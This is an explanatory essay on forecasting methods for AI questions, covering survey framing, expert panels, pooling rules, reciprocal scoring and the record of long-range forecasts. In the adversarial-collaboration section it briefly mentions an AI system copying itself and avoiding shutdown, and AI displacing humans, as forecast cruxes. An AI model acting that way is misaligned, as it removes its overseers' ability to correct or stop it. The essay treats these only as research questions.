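The 2023 forecasts for machine intelligence and for the automation of every occupation, which people still quote as current, were 69 years apart. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the gap was still 56 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers do not know why it is so large, though they think the definitions and phrasing contribute. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires companies to adopt the technology as well as engineers to build it, but the question asks when machines could do every occupation, whether or not companies have adopted them. Perhaps people think of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation"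 and of software when they read "machine intelligence".

Whatever the cause, an organiser who asked only one of these questions would have published a date half a century away from the answer to the other, with no sign that anything was wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that even within a single definition, framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years, for example when the question asks for the probability by a given year instead of the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

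The fall in both dates is more credible than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asked much the same questions in each survey. But the group received only 2,052 replies to its 19,874 invitations for the latest survey, and analysed 1,580 of them. Its researchers think the survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared.

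The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An organiser can detect such effects by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a different version of the question. If the answers differ a lot, the organiser should publish both sets.

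### Base rates, ranges and reasons

A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past or, for a quantity, its recent level. People who start from one are less likely to be swayed by a vivid story, so LEAP prints past figures beside its questions. Those figures can be wrong. For the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, panellists saw a baseline of 2%, from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline they saw, but only about four times the better estimate. Had they seen the better estimate, they might have forecast 37% if they were thinking in multiples, or still 18% if they were thinking about how offices will work in 2030.

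For uncertain quantities, LEAP usually asks each person for three numbers. In her judgment, the 25th percentile has a one-in-four chance of being too high, the 50th is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the 75th has a three-in-four chance of being too high. On work hours, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. People most often err by giving ranges that are too narrow, which can be detected only after many questions have resolved. About half of the outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, and if only a quarter do, she was overconfident.

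Participants in LEAP's first three waves wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Reading these explanations before publication is the easiest way to find out whether people answered the wrong question. They also show when similar forecasts depend on different beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed data centre construction to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn companies far more money. The two groups would react very differently to a fall in technology shares. Explanations can also reveal that experts relied on the same source. If thirty experts all cite one report, the organiser has much less evidence than thirty separate opinions would suggest.

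### Letting experts revise: Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

LEAP's members see the group's results after each wave and answer some questions again about a year later. Other methods have experts revise their forecasts within a single exercise, or test the experts instead.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study from two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's experts gave much lower probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030, at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is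 rapid. The two results are compatible because LEAP's experts were forecasting a much more severe event.

Delphi's main weakness is that experts may move towards the group's answer because that is easier than defending their own. The organiser should suspect this if the answers converge but the written reasons contain nothing new, or if experts with unusual views stop replying. She should keep the first-round answers, which are the only ones the experts gave independently. The MIT panel still disagreed on some things at the end. When the experts named their three main concerns, the most common category, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

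The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to each other. Each expert first researches the question and answers alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest and then a best guess. For quantities, experts also state how confident they are that the truth lies in their range. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence would support the extremes and whether everyone understood the question in the same way, but does not try to reach agreement. Everyone then answers privately again, and the organiser averages the second answers, usually with equal weights. Discussion clears up misunderstandings faster than written rounds do, but a confident speaker can pull people towards a mistaken view. Second answers that cluster around one person's first answer are a warning sign of this.

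Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well in a test, so the experts don't need to discuss their forecasts with each other. The organiser writes perhaps 20 "seed" questions from the experts' field, to which she knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question, which divides the possible values into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below her 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th.

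Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. A pattern of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1, one of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a threshold. The organiser uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

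| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contact between experts** | Anonymous summaries | Discussion after a private first answer | None needed |
| **Revision** | Several rounds | One | None needed |
| **Final figure** | Usually the last round's median | Usually the plain average of second answers | Average weighted by test results |
| **Sign of trouble** | Answers converge without new reasons | Answers cluster around one speaker's | One or two experts have nearly all the weight |

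Cooke's method suits subjects where the test questions resemble the real ones, such as the failure rates of pipes and valves. For AI, an organiser could test experts by asking them to predict what share of companies the next official survey will find using it. But an expert who is good at predicting next quarter's figure may have no special insight into work in 2040, and a calibration score can make the weight given to her forecasts look better justified than it is. IDEA is probably the best default for long-run questions about AI, mainly because so many errors in this field come from misunderstanding the question.

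### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% that a country will pass a particular AI law by 2030. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%.

To pool the forecasts through their odds, the organiser first divides each probability by one minus itself, which gives 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 1.5. She then takes the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, which is 0.248. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back into a probability, 0.248/1.248, or about 20%. Extremising pushes the result further from 50% by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds become 0.248^1.5 = 0.124 and the probability falls to about 11%.

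The mean's Brier score is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.563 if the law passes and 0.25² = 0.063 if it does not (lower is better).

| Pooling rule | Forecast | Brier score if the law passes | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| **Median** | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 20% | 0.642 | 0.040 |
| **Extremised, exponent 1.5** | 11% | 0.792 | 0.012 |

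One outcome cannot show which rule is best, because the lowest forecast always scores best when the event does not happen. Suppose the same four forecasts were given for each of 100 similar laws. If 10 passed, the extremised forecasts would have an average score of 0.090 and the means 0.113, where lower is better. If 25 passed, the means would do better, scoring 0.188 against 0.207. The two rules would tie if 18 passed.

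The mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual experts' scores, and it is better by exactly the variance of their forecasts. In this example, if the law fails, the experts' scores average 0.1005, the variance is 0.038, and the mean scores 0.0625. The mean also lets a worried minority affect the result, which is an advantage if they may know something that the others don't, but it lets one careless answer affect the result too. If the highest forecast were 95% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 32% and the median would stay at 20%.

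That stability makes the median a sensible choice when some people have probably misread the question. LEAP uses it for most purposes, and Tetlock and Karger note that it performs well across many contexts compared with more elaborate rules. They switch to the mean when the options must add up to 100%, because medians may not. If three experts divide their probability 70–20–10, 10–70–20 and 20–10–70 among three scenarios, the median for each scenario is 20% and the total is 60%. The mean and median can differ greatly when answers are skewed. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the mean probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control was 18.3%, and the median was 10%.

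The geometric mean of odds is useful for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters but barely changes an ordinary average. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast zero, so the organiser has to set a minimum or reject such answers.

Extremising needs the most justification. The argument for it is that experts hedge because each lacks evidence the others have, so the combined forecast should be more confident than the typical individual one. This argument doesn't apply if they have all read the same articles. Extremising can also move the forecast in the wrong direction, because it moves it away from 50%, while the evidence may have moved the experts away from a different base rate. Suppose 10% of similar bills become law, and two experts each find independent evidence that raises their forecast to 20%. Together, the evidence justifies a forecast of 36%, but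 extremising with an exponent of 1.5 on the odds would give 11%. An organiser should extremise only if she can choose the exponent using many resolved questions of the same kind, and there are none for AI's long-run effects.

### Publishing the spread

A pooled figure does not show whether the experts disagree with each other or are individually unsure. The two can be separated because the total variance is the average variance within the experts' forecasts plus the variance between their central forecasts. If one expert expects 10% and another 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance is 100 within experts and 100 between them, so each accounts for half of the total.

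LEAP's experts are almost exactly like this, with 49% of the variation in their forecasts due to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If they all came to share the same central forecasts, about half of the variation would remain. LEAP asked them how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. The median probability was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The median alone does not show that many experts had nearly opposite expectations.

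Organisers can also accidentally understate the spread of forecasts. For assisted work hours in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, a range that reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty. When Tetlock and Karger combined every expert's whole distribution, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

### LEAP's latest waves

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, on how important AI will be in 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'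 from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down.

In the same wave, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming they do agree by then, was 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would reach an overall probability of 50% in the late 2050s, because 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. People will probably misquote 2050 as the date when experts put the overall probability at 50%.

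Some of the panel's near-term forecasts have already turned out too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five of the 15 problems. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected that, by the end of the year, a model would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR had already measured just over three hours before that survey closed. These results suggest that the panel underestimates how fast AI improves on tests. They are weaker evidence about its forecasts for jobs or health, which also depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt the technology.

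In the next two waves, experts gave conditional forecasts. The figures below are median forecasts from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026.

| Outcome | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100** | 2% | 10% |
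| **Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031** | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| **Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050** | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| **US life expectancy in 2100** | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts thus expect rapid progress to bring both more danger and better health, but not to make people much more satisfied with their lives. World life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

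### Questions that will not resolve in time

LEAP can pay forecasters for accuracy on a question about 2026, but for a question about 2100 they would have to wait too long for the prize. Reciprocal scoring rewards careful answers now. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups that do not communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the median of another group, whose members are paid in the same way. If everyone believes that the others are competent and diligent, the best guess at their answer is whatever the evidence supports, so forecasters have a reason to study the evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute's 2022 contest on threats to humanity, used this method for its long-range questions.

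Forecasters are rewarded for matching the other group's answer, which may be wrong. A forecaster who believes the risk is 2%, but expects the other group to settle on 8% because of a famous report, earns more by answering 8%. She also has a reason to ignore any good evidence that only she has found. As with forecasts of a bank run, more than one answer could be self-consistent. In principle, both groups could answer 50% to every question and receive full marks.

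LEAP's question about rapid progress has the same problem, because it rewards people for predicting a vote. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended this approach to titotal using the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's predictions of his colleagues' answers are still useful, because an organiser can reward him for getting them right. titotal replied that one answer cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Both points are fair, so an organiser should ask for both Bob's own probability and his prediction of the others'. She can also test reciprocal scoring on some questions that will resolve within a year, checking whether it produces forecasts as accurate as those from people she pays by Brier score.

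### AI systems as forecasters

An organiser can now ask AI systems the same questions at far lower cost. On short-run questions, the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that reports accuracy on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100 (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*). In a column published in Arabic by the newspaper *Al Bayan*, Tim Harford gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. The institute announced the result in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which was earlier than its own panel had expected. The median superforecaster had predicted that AI would beat the human score by 2028, and the median expert had said 2030,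 according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The objection is sound, although the company has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

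Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid the problem and support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, they had led by about 20. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, which shows that a larger panel can forecast worse if most of its new members are weak.

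Neither people nor machines have clearly beaten betting markets. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions for which entrants receive the current market price and found that no entrant, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably improved on that price. AI systems also seem weaker on conditional questions, which matter most for policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier, and that the institute's researchers thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters. An organiser could reasonably include an AI system as one more panellist and publish its answers separately. As with a person, its record on questions that resolve within months is limited evidence of how well it can answer a question about 2040.

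## Judging how far long-run expert forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, so readers have to judge it by indirect evidence, much of which is weak. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing old predictions that came true and pessimists listing embarrassing failures. A fair test has to score every forecast in a set, and takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy also points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score, or can only be scored with information that is hard to find.

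In the meantime, a reader can make four checks.

- **Resolved questions.** Find forecasts by the same people that events have already settled, and make sure nobody has picked out the successes.
- **Simple baselines.** Compare the forecasts with rules that need no expertise, such as predicting no change or continuing the recent trend.
- **Accuracy and calibration by horizon.** Score five-year and twenty-year forecasts separately, because a single average can hide a decline.
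- **Links between short-run and long-run answers.** See whether people who did well on early questions give different long-run forecasts from people who did badly.

Baselines are especially important when events are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 possible events happen. An expert with a Brier score of 0.06 (lower is better) does much better than someone who always answers 50%, who scores 0.25, but slightly worse than someone who always answers 0%, who scores 0.05.

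### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence of this kind about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They first forecast alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then a mixed team, and finally read what another team had written. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and could win prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

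By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH (competition mathematics)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
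| **MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **QuALITY (questions about long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On any single question, the result favoured the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is a fairer measure of the evidence than combining all four questions. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1, but this assumes that the four results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have been wrong four times.

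Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and progress there was slower than either group had predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

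Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where such rules are hard to beat. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

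### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whose long-run forecasts to believe. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, and for extinction, which includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
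|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **AI extinction** | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view. If accurate forecasters had mostly agreed about 2100, that would have been some reason to trust their forecasts for that year.

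This doesn't show that short-run skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that true skill had a correlation of −0.3 with estimates of AI risk, but accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's scores (both numbers are invented). The correlation between scores and estimates would then be −0.15, which is about the weakest that can be distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people. More questions will resolve in 2030 and allow a better test. For now, the tournament's accuracy results don't support either a high or a low estimate of extinction risk.

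People who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts, but 3% among the five experts who made up the top fifth at predicting others' answers. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may already have known. Hadshar therefore warns that their advantage may come from belonging to a small social group.

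The disagreement also persisted through four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this became easier as the risk of being proved wrong fell. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The format may also have contributed. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details.

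*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* goes further and argues that the tournament's long-range answers are more like an opinion poll than forecasts. That seems right for the 2100 figures taken alone. They are carefully considered opinions, but no one has yet shown that the people who hold them can predict such events.

### Forecasts that waited twenty-five years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence on long horizons in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Participants gave the probability that various countries would test and officially declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple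 rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always gives the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Others | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons, 5 years** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Nuclear weapons, 10 years** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Nuclear weapons, 25 years** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
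| **Borders, 5 years** | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders, 10 years** | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| **Borders, 25 years** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists' error after 25 years was half that of the true-frequency rule. Specialists and non-specialists were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from distinguishing countries that would test weapons from those that would not. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else. Their error was more than a third lower than the true-frequency rule's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

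The nuclear result is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. On average, the specialists gave those three countries probabilities of 71% to 75% over 25 years, but they also gave 52% to Iran, which did not change status. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm.

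*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, adopts an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. Expertise helps most when the same few causes operate each time but are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. By this reasoning, experts on AI should be better at forecasting how much computing power companies will install than how AI will change family life or elections. Forecasting work in 2040 is probably more like forecasting borders, because work depends on different laws, employers and unions in each country.

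The same study shows why a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better. Similarly, every year without an AI catastrophe improves the record of people who think one is unlikely. But if the risk were 1% a year, there would be an 82% chance of avoiding one for twenty years.

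Even before the outcomes are known, a reader can check whether a forecaster's probabilities for different periods are consistent. If the risk of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Many people don't raise their estimates enough for longer periods. In the 25-year study, the nuclear specialists' forecasts were the closest to this formula.

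Conditional forecasts allow a similar check. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The same superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by AI without this condition had been 0.225%. If one person held both views, and meant extinction by AI each time, she could give artificial general intelligence at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because with any higher chance the risk from that route alone would exceed her total. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but an organiser could check each forecaster's own numbers and, if they conflict, ask which one she wants to change.

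### Older predictions of AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when machines would reach human-level intelligence. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, soon enough to interest readers but far enough away that they may have forgotten the prediction by the time it could be checked. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to ones that had already failed.

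The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed were mostly dates that people had volunteered in print. Someone who expected human-level AI in three centuries, or never, had less reason to write about it, so the collection probably makes past opinion look more optimistic than it was. It also doesn't show that forecasters always postpone the date as time passes. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 37 years away in 2022 and about 18 years away in December 2024. Researchers have therefore moved the date earlier, although it now falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

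### Recent panel forecasts against events

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts have had less time to be tested, but the early ones show the same tendency as those from the 2022 tournament. GPT-5.2 soon passed the panel's forecast for 2026 on a hard programming test, a section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The test's problems change over time, so a later model could score lower on a newer set without being any worse. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by counting the best score on any of the sets, so the result for 2026 cannot be lower than GPT-5.2's 33%.

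The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of such problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five out of 15. A model that solved 14% on average would do that well or better about one time in twenty, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely if companies tested many models. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together. The panel's forecast was still too low, since the question asked what the best single model could do.

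Forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, also need to be compared with results at the same success rate. A system has a longer horizon at 50% success than at 80%, so comparing the panel's 80% forecast with the more widely quoted 50% figure would exaggerate the error. The panel forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which was close to what METR had already measured. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon grows equally fast, three hours in May would become six by December. The year is not over, but the trend would have been a more natural starting point for the forecast than the current level.

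The panel's median expert also expected AI to take longer to match superforecasters than it apparently did, so both of the panel's clear misses were underestimates of AI progress. But both concern what AI systems can do, not their effects on society. Experts can also expect change too early, as the overestimates of climate technology show.

One of the panel's social forecasts can soon be partly tested. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% by late 2025, and the median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Part of the question concerns 2026. A large change by then would be a reason to doubt the forecast for 2040, though the share could also stay near 7% in 2026 and change in the fourteen years after.

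### What eight weeks of argument changed

Events cannot yet settle the dispute about AI and extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* examines why people disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about the risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the Effective Altruism movement.

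The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and practised summarising each other's views, which they did well. Over the project, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

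The discussion accounted for only part of that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

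An example from the institute shows why even a good crux will probably change a forecast only slightly. A concerned person gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it did not, she would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, as it has to be if her beliefs are consistent. She therefore thinks the large change is unlikely and most likely expects to raise her estimate by only 4.7 percentage points. The institute also found that the most informative questions for concerned people and for sceptics were mostly different, so an event that changes one group's mind may not change the other's.

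The collaboration was more successful at locating the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups were also fairly close on the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant thought that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

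The groups disagreed about how soon AI would take control and how hard it would be to stop. This is more useful to a minister than the two headline percentages, which could be misread as a disagreement about whether AI would become powerful. The exercise is also a reason not to expect more discussion among the same people to produce a single number. But it included only 22 people, whom the organisers deliberately chose because they disagreed strongly, so it does not show that discussion never helps.

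### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not use such probabilities at all. Their argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A government should restrict what people do because of a probability only if someone can justify that probability to people who doubt it.
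2. There are three ways to justify it: by how often similar events have happened, by a well-tested theory, or by the judgement of people with a record of accuracy.
3. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened before.
4. No well-tested theory allows anyone to calculate the risk, as the laws of motion do for an asteroid.
5. Nobody has shown that they can accurately forecast events so rare and unlike the past.
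6. Therefore governments should not base restrictions on the probability that AI will cause extinction.

Critics can question the first premise because governments often have to act before experts agree, for example at the start of an epidemic. The premise is more plausible for a ban on developing AI than for a less burdensome precaution, such as requiring companies to report dangerous test results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such precautions if they make sense across a wide range of estimates.

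The third premise is harder to reject than it first appears. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration had a comparison to draw on: the concerned group used the extinction of less intelligent species, and the sceptics used the usual slowness of change. But the estimate differs by a factor of more than a hundred depending on which comparison is chosen, and no statistical test can show which is right. The fourth premise is widely accepted. People worried about AI have theories about how it might come to pursue dangerous goals, but these theories do not yield a number that anyone has tested.

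On the fifth premise, defenders of the forecasts can cite the nuclear specialists who did well over 25 years, but the events in that study happened in about 12% of cases, and judging forecasts of much rarer events takes far more evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and another gives 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the second's imply a 90% chance, so if none happens, the evidence favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1. It would take 300 such questions with no events to favour the second by 15 to 1, and nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who want to improve these forecasts, agree in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard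 to find.

The argument therefore shows that no single figure, such as 12% or 0.38%, should be treated as a measured risk in a cost-benefit calculation. It does not show that the risk is small. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide what to do about AI, and doing nothing is reasonable only if the danger is low enough. The forecasts may support some conclusions that don't depend on the exact figure. Hadshar reports that when the 2022 participants divided extra money between threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their probabilities were very different. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%.

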